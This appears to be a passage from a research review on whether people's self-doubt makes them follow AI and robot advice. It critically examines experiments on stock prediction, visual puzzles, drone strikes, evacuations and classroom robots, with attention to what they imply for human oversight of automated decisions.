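| AI labelled 80% accurate | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| AI right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

People switched much more often when they were unsure, and the AI's stated accuracy then made less difference. Labeling the AI as more accurate raised switching by 13.8 points for high-confidence answers but only 5.1 for low-confidence ones. The smaller increase was not statistically significant, and Takayanagi and colleagues did not test whether the two increases differed from each other. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice when they were confident, but followed wrong advice slightly more often when they were unsure. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for human oversight, because unsure reviewers give way more often without being more selective.

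Whether the extra switching was justified depends on how often participants were right without help, which Takayanagi and colleagues don't report. Suppose they were right 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 50% of the time, the formula gives a final accuracy of 65.4% at the lower switch rate and 61.5% at the higher one, so the extra switching lowers accuracy by about 4 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the extra switching raises accuracy by about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.5%.

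This illustration assumes that people were equally accurate whether or not they were confident. If low-confidence answers were right only 55% of the time, the extra switching would lower accuracy by about 1 point with the worse AI and raise it by nearly 7 points with the better one. Participants may even have switched too little. Few people can predict share prices with 80% accuracy from about 50 words of text, so if the 80% label was true, they should have followed that AI in nearly every disagreement. They followed it in fewer than half, even when they were unsure.

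Takayanagi and colleagues write in their abstract that shaping people's self-confidence can improve the performance of people working with AI "by nearly 50%". This figure comes from two relative changes in the switch rate, not from a gain in accuracy. Moving from high to low confidence would raise the adoption of correct advice from 27.9% to 41.2%, an increase of 47.6%. Moving from low to high confidence would cut the adoption of wrong advice from 43.2% to 20.9%, a decrease of 51.6%.

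Both figures depend on perfect control over people's confidence. Getting both benefits would require making people unsure whenever the AI was right and confident whenever it was wrong. Anyone who knew when the AI was right could give people the correct answer instead. Even with perfect control, accuracy would rise by far less than 50%. If people were right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors, these switch rates would raise final accuracy from about 74% to 77%.

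The calculation also assumes that changing people's confidence would change how often they switch, but Takayanagi and colleagues measured confidence in this comparison rather than manipulating it. Part of the difference may come from the slider. Moving 30 points towards the AI's answer takes someone who started at 10 past zero, which counts as a switch, but leaves someone who started at 80 on the same side. Low-confidence answers could therefore have a higher switch rate even if everyone responded equally to the advice. Comparing how far people moved the slider would help to check this.

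### Finding out whether self-doubt is the cause

Even with a better scale, at least three other things could link low confidence to switching to the machine's answer. One is real ability, since less confident people may also make more mistakes and recognise them when the machine disagrees. They would then switch regardless of what they believed about their ability.

Difficulty can have a similar effect. A vague summary makes people unsure, but they may also follow the AI because they expect it to handle vague summaries better or because they don't want to work through the text again.

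Some people habitually trust others' answers, and the same people may tend to avoid the ends of a confidence slider. Takayanagi and colleagues used one median for the whole sample, so a habitually cautious person could contribute mostly low-confidence answers. Comparing each person's less confident answers with their own more confident ones would remove stable differences between people, including habits and general ability, but not differences in difficulty between cases.

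Random assignment deals with all three. Researchers can, for example, use the false feedback described earlier, telling randomly chosen participants that they did badly on a test and the rest that they did well. Giving a third group equally bad news about an unrelated skill would help separate the effect of mood from that of lowered self-efficacy. This comparison would not rule out the possibility that bad news about the task itself makes people think the task is too hard for humans and better left to machines.

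An experimenter can raise or lower self-efficacy without telling participants anything false by giving them easy or hard practice cases. Some people then have a run of successes and others a run of failures, which Bandura considered an especially strong influence on self-efficacy. Everyone later works on the same cases. But hard practice might also make people more skilled, or just more tired, so the experimenter has to check that both groups are equally accurate before they see any advice.

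An experimenter can also change the evidence in a way that affects confidence but not accuracy. A benefits file might contain a doctor's finding once, or repeat it in three letters that add nothing new. The repetition could make a reviewer surer of her answer without making it more likely to be right. But this changes her confidence in one case, not her belief in her general ability.

Takayanagi and colleagues came close to this design. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts and assigned the versions at random. People were more confident with the positive and negative versions than with the neutral one. They didn't report whether people also switched less often with those versions. That analysis would have given better evidence of cause than the comparison of high and low confidence. They would also have needed to check accuracy, since positive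 wording may push people towards predicting a rise.

Another option is to choose cases by how confident people are about them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) piloted 214 predictions with 315 people, asking whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. From the average confidence ratings, they identified 54 predictions that people felt sure about and 52 that they felt unsure about. They recorded separately whether most people were right, because people were confidently wrong about some predictions. In one experiment, they randomly assigned participants to sets of cases that differed in how sure people tended to be when they agreed or disagreed with a model. Researchers could use a similar pilot to select cases that people feel sure or unsure about but get right equally often.

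All of these designs need a check that the manipulation worked. After the feedback or practice, but before any advice appears, participants should rate their ability at the task, their confidence in each first answer, their opinion of the machine and their mood. Ideally, the manipulation changes only the first two. If confidence doesn't fall, researchers can't conclude anything about self-doubt from a lack of extra switching. If the first answers also get worse, because discouraged people try less hard, some of the extra switching may be justified. Answering the questions might make people dwell on their doubts, so it is worth having some participants skip them.

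The main comparison should include everyone in the group they were assigned to. Dropping people whose confidence didn't fall undoes the random assignment, because those who remain in the bad-news group may be unusually easy to discourage and also unusually ready to take advice.

Experimenters can keep feedback from affecting participants' first answers by having them answer every case, then giving them feedback on a separate test of the same skill, and only then showing them the machine's recommendations. Both groups give their first answers under the same conditions, so any later difference in switching can't be due to one group having tried less hard on those answers. Experimenters should report switching separately for right and wrong advice. If both rates rise by the same amount, self-doubt has made people more willing to follow advice without making them more selective about which advice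 they follow.

False feedback also raises an ethical problem because it deceives people about themselves and may upset them. People sometimes keep believing the feedback even after an experimenter explains that it was invented. Experimenters should therefore tell participants before they leave that the feedback was random, show them how it was chosen, and let them withdraw their data. An unfamiliar laboratory task is safer than a test of someone's professional skill. Misleading working reviewers about their performance would be much harder to defend, since their doubts could affect decisions about real claimants.

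Experimenters can sometimes avoid lying to participants. They can tell everyone their true score, then compare it with the average of a strong group for some participants and of a weak group for others, naming the group each time. Both comparisons are accurate, but the one with the strong group is more discouraging, so participants still need an explanation afterwards.

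## What experiments with automated and AI advice show

In most studies, people who are less confident follow automated advice more. These studies usually compare different people, or one set of answers with another, so they don't show whether low confidence was the cause. In a few experiments, researchers changed people's confidence or gave them a losing streak, and those with less reason to feel confident took somewhat more advice. But the advice in those experiments was general tips on playing a card game, not a machine's answer to each case.

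### Confidence in a single answer

The steepest drop in reliance occurred in a small experiment with visual puzzles. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students grids of patterns with one panel missing. The students picked the missing panel from eight options and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The screen showed that the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time.

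A student and the AI disagreed in 206 cases. Students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1, compared with 35.9% when they had rated it at 5. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. The gap between the two rates is wider than the one Takayanagi and colleagues found for stock predictions, partly because it compares the two ends of the confidence scale rather than its upper and lower halves.

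Cohen and colleagues accounted for whether the first answer was right, so the pattern isn't simply due to unsure students making more mistakes. But they had not planned this analysis, and each student contributed at most eight disagreements, because each of the two blocks of puzzles ended at the fourth disagreement. The analysis also doesn't compare a student's unsure answers with the same student's sure ones, so a few students who habitually gave low ratings and went along with the AI could have produced much of the difference.

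The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI had been right on 76% of these puzzles, and its mistakes had been independent of theirs, it would have been right and the student wrong more than five times as often as the reverse. In that case, the unsure students were right to follow the AI, and the confident ones should have followed it more often. The AI may have done worse than 76%, though, because that figure was a rough average for two different systems and the researchers favoured hard puzzles.

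Cohen and colleagues don't report whether unsure students were better or worse at choosing which of the AI's answers to adopt. They warn that the link between confidence and adoption doesn't necessarily mean people relied on the AI more appropriately.

### Asking for advice and using it

Chong and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* that people's confidence in themselves matters more than their confidence in the AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that self-confidence was the main factor in all of Chong and colleagues' test groups. People with low self-confidence were more willing to rely on the AI, and those with high self-confidence sometimes rejected its advice unfairly.

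Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves when the AI performed poorly and entered what they call a "vicious cycle" of relying on it. Someone might follow bad advice, do badly, decide she is no good at the task, and then follow bad advice more readily the next time. If reviewers react this way, some will defer to a system more as it gets worse.

In a later study, people's confidence in themselves and their confidence in generative AI mattered about equally. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to write plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each plan, participants rated both kinds of confidence. They could then press a button to see a plan that a version of GPT-4 had written in advance, and use as much of it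 as they liked.

Participants asked for the AI's plan on 81% of events. One standard deviation more self-confidence cut the odds of asking by about four-fifths, while one standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied them by about five. These effects are almost equal and opposite, as Lee's rule of trust minus self-confidence would predict.

Self-confidence had much less to do with how closely people followed the AI's plan once they had it. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between the AI's text and the participant's, from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by only 0.03. Most people who asked for the plan stayed close to it, and 53% of their plans had a similarity above 0.8.

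At the end of the session, participants also rated how good they were at planning events in general, which is closer to self-efficacy. Those who rated themselves lower had asked for the AI's plan more often but hadn't followed it significantly more closely. Confidence about the particular event predicted both. So a general belief about one's ability may affect whether people look for help but have little effect on how they use it. This makes the results harder to apply to reviewers, who usually see the recommendation without asking for it.

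To see whether people checked the AI's work, Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from each of its plans. The AI's text made people more likely to miss that step. Participants who asked for the plan included it 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't ask. Self-confidence made no significant difference. The text did help people write fuller plans, as those who asked covered 55% of the points in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

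People chose whether to ask in that study, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers decided at random who saw the AI's plan for two of the events. Those who saw it included fewer of the steps that the researchers had removed, 18% compared with 25%, but again covered more of the model answer, 56% compared with 44%. This is good evidence that the advice itself made people overlook things. (GPT-4 also scored the plans, which could have favoured text that resembled its own.)

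People who had turned down the AI's help wrote plans that covered only 27% of the model answer, while people randomly assigned to work without it covered 44%. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in other ways, but there is no sign that people declined help because they were unusually good planners. Some may just have wanted to finish quickly.

The second study varied who got advice, not how confident people felt, so it can't show that self-doubt makes people rely on AI. It found that more confident people included more of the missing steps, whether or not they had seen the AI's plan. They may have known more about planning events or been more willing to add to what was in front of them.

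### Practice scores that were mostly luck

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger test, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured.

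In most of these rounds, respondents gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having completed "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The researchers randomized the type of adviser, its description and whether the recommendation was right.

Respondents who got none of the five practice rounds right changed their answers in over 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. With age, education, country and other differences held constant, the rate was about 1.1 percentage points lower for each extra correct practice answer, or 5.5 points lower for all five.

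These rates look low because they include rounds in which the recommendation matched the respondent's answer. The recommendations were right about half the time, so they would have differed from respondents' answers in about half the rounds, however good respondents were at the task. If respondents seldom changed an answer that matched the recommendation, they changed their answer in roughly 50% of the rounds where the two differed at the bottom of the scale and 36% at the top.

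Horowitz and Kahn call the practice score a measure of self-confidence, but they never asked respondents how confident they felt. This is a less serious weakness than usual because the scores, which would normally also reflect ability, had surprisingly little to do with it here. The average was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing between two answers would average 2.5. The standard deviation was 1.21, close to the figure of about 1.12 that luck alone would have produced if every respondent had had the same 53% chance of getting each aircraft right.

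So most of the difference between a respondent with one right answer and a respondent with four was luck. People got good or bad news from the practice rounds almost at random, much like the false feedback an experimenter might use to lower self-efficacy, but without the deception. This makes Horowitz and Kahn's result better evidence of cause than an ordinary comparison between strong and weak performers, though they don't make this argument themselves.

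It still isn't a proper experiment on self-doubt. Some of the variation in practice scores reflected ability, and people who paid little attention may have both scored lower and changed their answers carelessly. No one checked whether a bad practice score made people feel less able. If it did, the effect of going from complete failure to complete success in practice was modest, at 5 to 7 points across all rounds.

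The advice was no better than chance, so following it more often could hardly have improved accuracy. People could gain only by following it when it was right. Among respondents who got fewer than three practice rounds right and knew little about AI, about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was correct fixed a mistake, and the rest introduced one. The share that fixed a mistake rose to nearly 70% among those who knew most about AI, though few respondents scored near the top of the AI knowledge scale.

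Low scorers also paid less attention to what they knew about the AI, changing their answers about equally often whether or not it had been fully tested. The best scorers followed a fully tested AI in about 20% of rounds and a partly tested one in 16%. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, stated accuracy also seemed to affect participants' switching less when they were unsure. Two experiments with such different tasks are not conclusive, but they suggest that telling reviewers how reliable a system is may have the least effect on those who doubt themselves.

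When the advice came from a fully trained human analyst, respondents changed their answers in about 24% of rounds, whatever their practice score. Self-doubt may therefore affect responses to a machine and to a human expert differently, which is a reason for caution about the experiments that follow.

### Experiments that changed people's confidence

*Thinking without knowing* (Stone, Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct attempt to lower people's confidence and measure the effect on their use of advice. The experiment used blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 points than the dealer without going over. The researchers first asked 115 psychology students how they would play various hands and how sure they were of each answer. The students were right 62.8% of the time, but their average confidence was 78.3%.

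Some groups of students then saw a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence. An experimenter explained the graph and suggested how to improve, which for most students meant giving lower confidence ratings. Other groups saw a graph of the odds of various outcomes in blackjack. Stone and colleagues expected this graph to raise confidence without raising skill, because it looked useful but was hard to turn into better play.

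The students then answered more questions. Average confidence fell from 78% to 72% in the groups that saw their own results and rose from 78% to 79% in the others. The percentage of right answers did not change significantly in either case, so the experiment had changed students' confidence without changing their knowledge.

Finally, the students played blackjack on a computer and could open a window of hints whenever they liked. Those with lowered confidence used the hints more, by roughly a third of a standard deviation on a measure that combined how often and how long students opened the window with what they said about using it. Stone and colleagues got a p-value of 0.03 with a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

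Two details of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. Setting up the personal graphs took longer than expected, so the researchers left out seven students who had played too few hands, all of them from the lower-confidence groups. The one-to-one talk about mistakes may also have made students more careful in general, apart from any effect on confidence. These students reported slightly more anxiety while playing and placed smaller bets, averaging $57 rather than $67.

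The lower-confidence students still reported 72% confidence, about nine points above the accuracy of the students as a whole. The experiment therefore shows what happens when overconfident people become less overconfident, but not what happens when people come to underestimate their ability, which is the greater concern for human oversight.

Using the hints was probably a good idea in this experiment. Students who opened them more often played better, judged by the standard strategy, with a correlation of 0.43. The experiment was too small to show whether they won more money, and Stone and colleagues don't report whether lowering confidence led to better play. Because every hint was sound, the experiment also can't show whether lower confidence makes people accept bad advice.

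Stone and colleagues compare their own experiment with one by Phillips and Landon, who gave some blackjack players a winning streak and others a losing streak. The winners then placed bigger bets and were less willing than the losers to take advice that would have improved their play. Bandura's account of self-efficacy would predict this. But Phillips and Landon did not measure confidence directly, so the losers may have taken advice for another reason, such as wanting to win their money back.

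Anxiety is another possible reason. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), in *Anxiety, advice, and the ability to discern*, found that feeling anxious leads people to seek and use more advice, though the advice came from another participant, not from a machine. Stone and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that anxiety can lower confidence. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which Davey, Jubb and Cameron lowered people's confidence by giving them false, discouraging feedback on a problem-solving task. Those people became more anxious and worried more about disasters.

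If self-doubt and tension can each produce the other, an experiment that changes one will usually change both. The distinction affects what might help a reviewer. Reassurance about her record should help if she doubts her ability, but if she is only tense, a break might help just as much.

None of these experiments both deliberately changed people's confidence and gave them a machine's recommended answer to each case, so none can show how often self-doubt makes people adopt a machine's wrong answers. Takayanagi and colleagues came closest by varying the wording of company summaries, but they did not report how this affected switching. Stone and colleagues also mention earlier research in which more confident people were less willing to use actuarial aids, which are statistical formulas for making predictions. These formulas are closer to an AI adviser than a list of blackjack hints is, and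 the pattern was the same.

It is uncertain whether the results for hints and human advisers also apply to machines. People can open a window of hints without committing to anything, whereas adopting an AI's answer means giving up their own. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, practice scores affected how often people followed an AI but not how often they followed a well-trained human analyst. Lowering a reviewer's confidence will probably make her follow an AI system more often, but the size of the effect is unknown.

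### From a general belief to a single case

A general belief such as "I'm not very good at this" can affect a decision only if it changes how people see the case in front of them. Spitzer and Holstein tested this with 240 people in the United States. The task was to judge from a person's age, education, occupation and working hours whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before starting, participants rated their own ability at the task and the AI's. Then, for each of 12 cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to solve it, and chose whether to do it themselves or hand it to the AI.

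The participants never saw the AI's answers or learned whether they had been right. Afterwards they did all 12 cases alone, so Spitzer and Holstein could tell whether handing over a case had been the better choice. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to see charts of how income varied with age and the other facts, or of how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people.

People's general beliefs about their own ability carried over strongly to single cases. Among participants without charts, those who rated their general ability 10 points higher also rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on the average case. None of the charts significantly weakened this link. People's general opinion of the AI also carried over, but much less when they had both kinds of chart. Information seems to change what people think of an AI more easily than what they think of themselves.

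This result suggests that showing a reviewer statistics about the system may not correct her self-doubt. But the session was short and gave participants no feedback on their own performance, so they had no new reason to change their view of themselves. Spitzer and Holstein suggest that people protect their self-image. A simpler explanation is that a chart of incomes doesn't show people how good they are at estimating incomes.

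People were much more likely to hand a case to the AI when they felt less able on that case than they did in general (a coefficient of −3.07 in log-odds). They were also more likely to hand it over when they thought the AI was better suited to the case than it was in general, but that coefficient was smaller, at 1.12. This agrees with Chong and colleagues' view that self-confidence matters more than confidence in the AI, although here people decided whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's answer.

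Spitzer and Holstein's analysis uses the difference between a person's self-efficacy rating for one case and her general rating. It doesn't include the general rating separately, so it doesn't show that people with low general self-efficacy hand over more cases. Someone who rates herself at 40 in general and 50 on a case has the same difference as someone at 80 and 90, although the first person probably has more reason to want help. General self-doubt may lower the ratings for each case and so lead people to hand over more of them, but Spitzer and Holstein measured these beliefs without changing them and did not test both steps together.

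The same difference in people's ratings of their own ability had a much smaller effect on performance, with a coefficient of −0.36 compared with −3.07 for handing cases to the AI. The negative sign means that outcomes were worse on cases where people felt unusually able. The participants seem to have kept some cases that they should have given to the AI, which was right 77% of the time when the researchers tested it on other data.

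Spitzer and Holstein see the gap between the two coefficients as a sign that people's reasons for delegating don't match what improves results. Some of the gap is unavoidable, though, because even a large change in delegation makes little difference to accuracy when the person and the AI are about equally good. If a person is right on 70% of cases and the AI on 77%, and she hands over 20 more cases out of every 100 without knowing which ones she would get wrong, she gains only 1.4 right answers on average.

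The researchers also describe participants as having an "AI optimism" bias, because people rated the AI higher on single cases than in general. In the group without charts, the average rating rose from 65% to 75%. But 75% is closer to the AI's measured accuracy of 77%, so the general opinion may have been too pessimistic. (The ratings were about how suitable the AI was, not how likely it was to be right, so the comparison is only approximate.)

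### People who misjudge their own performance

*Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimated themselves relied on AI too little, as we would expect if self-doubt leads to reliance. In the experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer to each one and could then change their own. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. The AI was right on four of the six.

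The researchers sorted people by whether their estimate was below, equal to or above their actual score. Converted to the terms used for the benefits reviewer, the results were:

| | Underestimated their score | Accurate | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Under-reliance rate | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Over-reliance rate | 33% | 59% | 73% |

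People who overestimated themselves switched much less often than the others and missed most of the AI's useful corrections. But people who underestimated themselves did not switch more than those who judged themselves accurately, and they were the best of the three groups at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. On the face of it, this contradicts the idea that self-doubting people give way too easily. (The over-reliance rates are very uncertain, because each person saw only two wrong answers from the AI and may have got those questions wrong too.)

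However, the groups are a poor guide to self-doubt, because the researchers used the same six questions to sort people and to measure their reliance. Two people might each begin with three right answers and guess that they finished with four. If one accepts two of the AI's corrections, she finishes with five and has underestimated herself. If the other rejects both, she finishes with three and has overestimated herself. They are in different groups only because one of them followed good advice. People who "overestimate" themselves would therefore appear to under-rely on the AI even if their opinion of themselves had no effect on their choices.

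Someone who underestimated her score may not have doubted herself much. A person who thought she got five right but got six is in the underestimating group, while a person who correctly thought she got only one right is in the accurate group. To test whether self-doubt makes people rely on advice, the researchers would have needed to ask them how well they expected to do before showing them any advice.

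About half the participants then took a short tutorial, in which they answered four more questions, learned the right answers and read explanations of any mistakes. Among the 87 of them who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions out of six to 1.1. Their switch rates went from 47% to 48% for those who had underestimated themselves and from 31% to 36% for those who had overestimated themselves, but neither change was statistically significant.

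The accuracy of people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI, but luck is a more likely explanation. People who score higher than they expect on six questions have often made lucky guesses, and they may not be as lucky again. If they had felt superior to the AI, they should also have switched less often, and they didn't. Luck is also a more likely explanation for the more accurate estimates after the tutorial, since extreme errors tend to shrink on a second attempt even without learning. Comparing these people with similar people who had no tutorial would show how much of either change the tutorial caused.

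## Following robots and AI assistants that are wrong

The blackjack hints were sound, and in several of the AI experiments the machine was more accurate than the people it advised, so following the advice was often sensible. Other researchers have had robots and AI assistants give random or false advice to see how readily people follow it and whether they learn to stop.

### A robot that disagreed at random

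*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone mission. At each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight grey aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde, meaning civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians, and rated their confidence from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). After getting the robot's opinion, they answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

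The robot told participants that it could process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with participants at half the destinations, whether they were right or wrong. Nobody told participants how accurate they or the robot had been. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

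| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| First answers right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switch rate when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| First confidence in answers people kept | 66 | 67 |
| First confidence in answers people changed | 49 | 50 |
| Confidence after changing | 48 | 54 |

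When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points in the first experiment and 23.7 in the second. Random advice could leave people below the 50% they would get by guessing because most first answers were right and the robot disagreed with right and wrong answers at the same rate, so most of its disagreements were wrong. A student in the first experiment who always gave way would have been right in about 28% of the disagreements.

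Holbrook and colleagues don't report switch rates separately for right and wrong advice. The rates for Experiment 1 can be estimated by assuming that people's first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall. In 1,000 disagreements, people would then have started with 721 right answers, switched 583 times and finished with 538 right answers. They must have given up 383 right answers and corrected 200 wrong ones. By this estimate, they switched about 53% of the time when the robot was wrong, which is the over-reliance rate, and about 72% of the time when it was right. The same calculation for Experiment 2 implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's statistical analysis. Perhaps their first answers were unusually accurate at the destinations where the robot disagreed.

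In both experiments, people mostly changed answers they were unsure of. Those who switched in Experiment 1 were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have adopted the robot's answer without much trust in it. The robot's agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points, even though it was just as uninformative as its disagreement.

The confidence ratings are points on a scale, not probabilities. A rating of 49 doesn't mean a student thinks she is probably wrong, since even a guess between two answers is right half the time. If she was guessing, switching did not lower her accuracy on average. Accuracy fell because people also switched on images they remembered better than chance.

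These results link uncertainty to deference, but they don't show that lower self-efficacy caused people to defer. The researchers measured confidence without trying to change it, so difficulty and habit could explain part of the link, as they could in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment. People were less confident in first answers that were wrong, and they changed those answers more often. They also rated their confidence on single images, not their ability at the task.

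The closest thing to a measure of self-efficacy came at the end of Experiment 2, when participants rated how well they and the robot could do the task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). On average, they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85. The better they thought the robot was compared with themselves, the more often they had switched, as Lee's rule of trust minus self-confidence would predict. But, as in Patton's experiments, people gave these ratings after making their choices. The analysis also used only the difference between the two ratings, so it can't separate a low opinion of oneself from a high opinion of the robot.

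Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants could have concluded from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. How strongly the disagreement supports that conclusion for a participant depends on how accurate she thinks she is. If she believes that she and the robot are each right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, she should expect about two disagreements in 12, so six should make her suspicious. But if she thinks she is only guessing, she should expect about six however good the robot is. Her self-doubt therefore keeps her from recognizing the best evidence she has that the robot is unreliable, which fits Rittenberg and colleagues' results.

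### Robots in an emergency, in a group and in a classroom

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants came out, the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it perform badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

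People in the smoky corridor may well have doubted that they could find the best way out, but the experiment doesn't show that self-doubt made them follow the robot, because it neither lowered their confidence nor compared confident people with unsure ones. Participants might have assumed that an emergency robot had information about where the fire was. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged and done what they thought the experimenters wanted. In the main experiment, the exit the robot indicated was real, so following it was not obviously a mistake. The follow-up with the dark room came closer to showing over-reliance, but it involved only a handful of people.

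In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would go along with a group of small humanoid robots that gave wrong answers. Participants compared the lengths of lines, a task that most people find easy. Adults went along with other people who gave wrong answers but resisted the robots. Children aged seven to nine did go along with the robots. Their accuracy fell from 87% when alone to 75% with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

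Here too, self-doubt is an inference. The children may have doubted their own eyes, but they may also have wanted to fit in or thought they were supposed to agree. The adults' behaviour fits the threshold rule, because someone who can plainly see which line is longer doesn't need advice. But the rule doesn't explain why they gave way to other people. They may have done so to avoid standing out, which has little to do with confidence in the answer.

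Adults are more open to a robot's influence when they can't easily check the answer. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) had 75 people estimate the distance between two dots that flashed on a screen. After each of 66 estimates, participants saw a partner's estimate and could move their own towards it. One group believed the partner was another participant, one a computer, and one the humanoid robot iCub. The same algorithm produced the partner's estimates for all three groups.

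Participants gave the robot's estimates an average weight of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the computer's and 0.23 for the other person's. The partner's estimates were off by about 10% of the distance on average, and the participants' own by about 20%. With those errors, the best weight for the partner's estimates was about 0.8, so all three groups relied on the advice too little. All three also rated their own accuracy above their partner's, though the robot group did so only slightly.

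Zonca and colleagues measured people's opinions of their own accuracy but did not manipulate them. People who thought they were better than the robot or computer gave its advice less weight. The group with a human partner showed no such link, and Zonca and colleagues think social norms influenced that group. They used ratings from the end of the session for this analysis, although participants had also rated their own accuracy before seeing any of the partner's estimates. Comparing those earlier ratings with later behaviour would have better tested whether self-doubt comes before reliance.

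One of their results suggests that people can take a disagreement with a robot as a sign of their own failing. Among people whose first estimate was far from their partner's, those with the robot gave its advice much more weight over the session than those with a person or computer. The three groups did not differ significantly when the first estimates were close. People who are far from a robot's estimate may assume that they misjudged the distance, whereas they may assume that a stranger is the one who misjudged it. Other explanations are possible, and from one estimate to the next, people in all three groups gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answer.

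*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) found that teenagers were easy to persuade of false answers. Forty Swedish high-school students answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, which they had covered in class. A talking robot then gave its own answer to each question, with four arguments for it, and the student answered again. The robot was wrong on the two easiest questions and right on the other six.

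| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 94 | 45 |
| Student adopted the robot's answer | 83 (88%) | 34 (76%) |
| Student kept their own answer | 11 (12%) | 11 (24%) |

The students followed the robot's advice at very high rates, and the difference between right and wrong advice was not statistically significant. They got no feedback, and the robot backed up its false answers with arguments that used real physics terms. Someone who half remembers Ohm's law may find it hard to say what is wrong with such arguments.

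González-Oliveras and colleagues varied how certain the robot appeared. It spoke faster and looked straight at the student when certain, and paused, tilted its head and used phrases such as "I might be wrong" when uncertain. Students followed it in 94.4% of disagreements when it appeared certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it was uncertain. But the robot always used its neutral manner on the two questions it got wrong, so the experiment does not show whether a hesitant manner would have made students less likely to follow its wrong answers.

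The researchers did not manipulate the students' self-confidence. They measured ability with a test a month earlier, and stronger students followed the robot as often as weaker ones. Students also described themselves in a questionnaire before the session. Those who considered themselves persuasive, or positive in difficult situations, went along with the robot about 30% less, but neither result was clearly statistically significant. Students who believed more strongly that effort leads to success went along with the robot's correct answers more. In Bandura's terms, that belief is closer to an outcome expectation than to self-efficacy. With more than 20 questions about students' characteristics and only 40 students, a few such differences would probably appear by chance.

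After the session, students also rated how certain they had been when they disagreed with the robot. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 2.97 for cases where the robot convinced them and 2.92 for those where they convinced the robot. Holbrook and colleagues found a large gap in certainty between the answers people changed and the ones they kept, but they collected a rating for every answer as it was given. The Swedish students summed up the whole session from memory, so their ratings are much weaker evidence.

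### Does a robot's body make a difference?

Holbrook and colleagues tested whether a robot is harder to contradict when it is physically present. If it is, robot experiments would exaggerate how much a reviewer reading text on a screen will defer. In Experiment 1, they randomly assigned students to a life-sized humanoid robot or to a projection of it that was the same height and behaved identically. Students thought the physical robot was slightly more intelligent, but its disagreement had no significantly greater effect on their answers.

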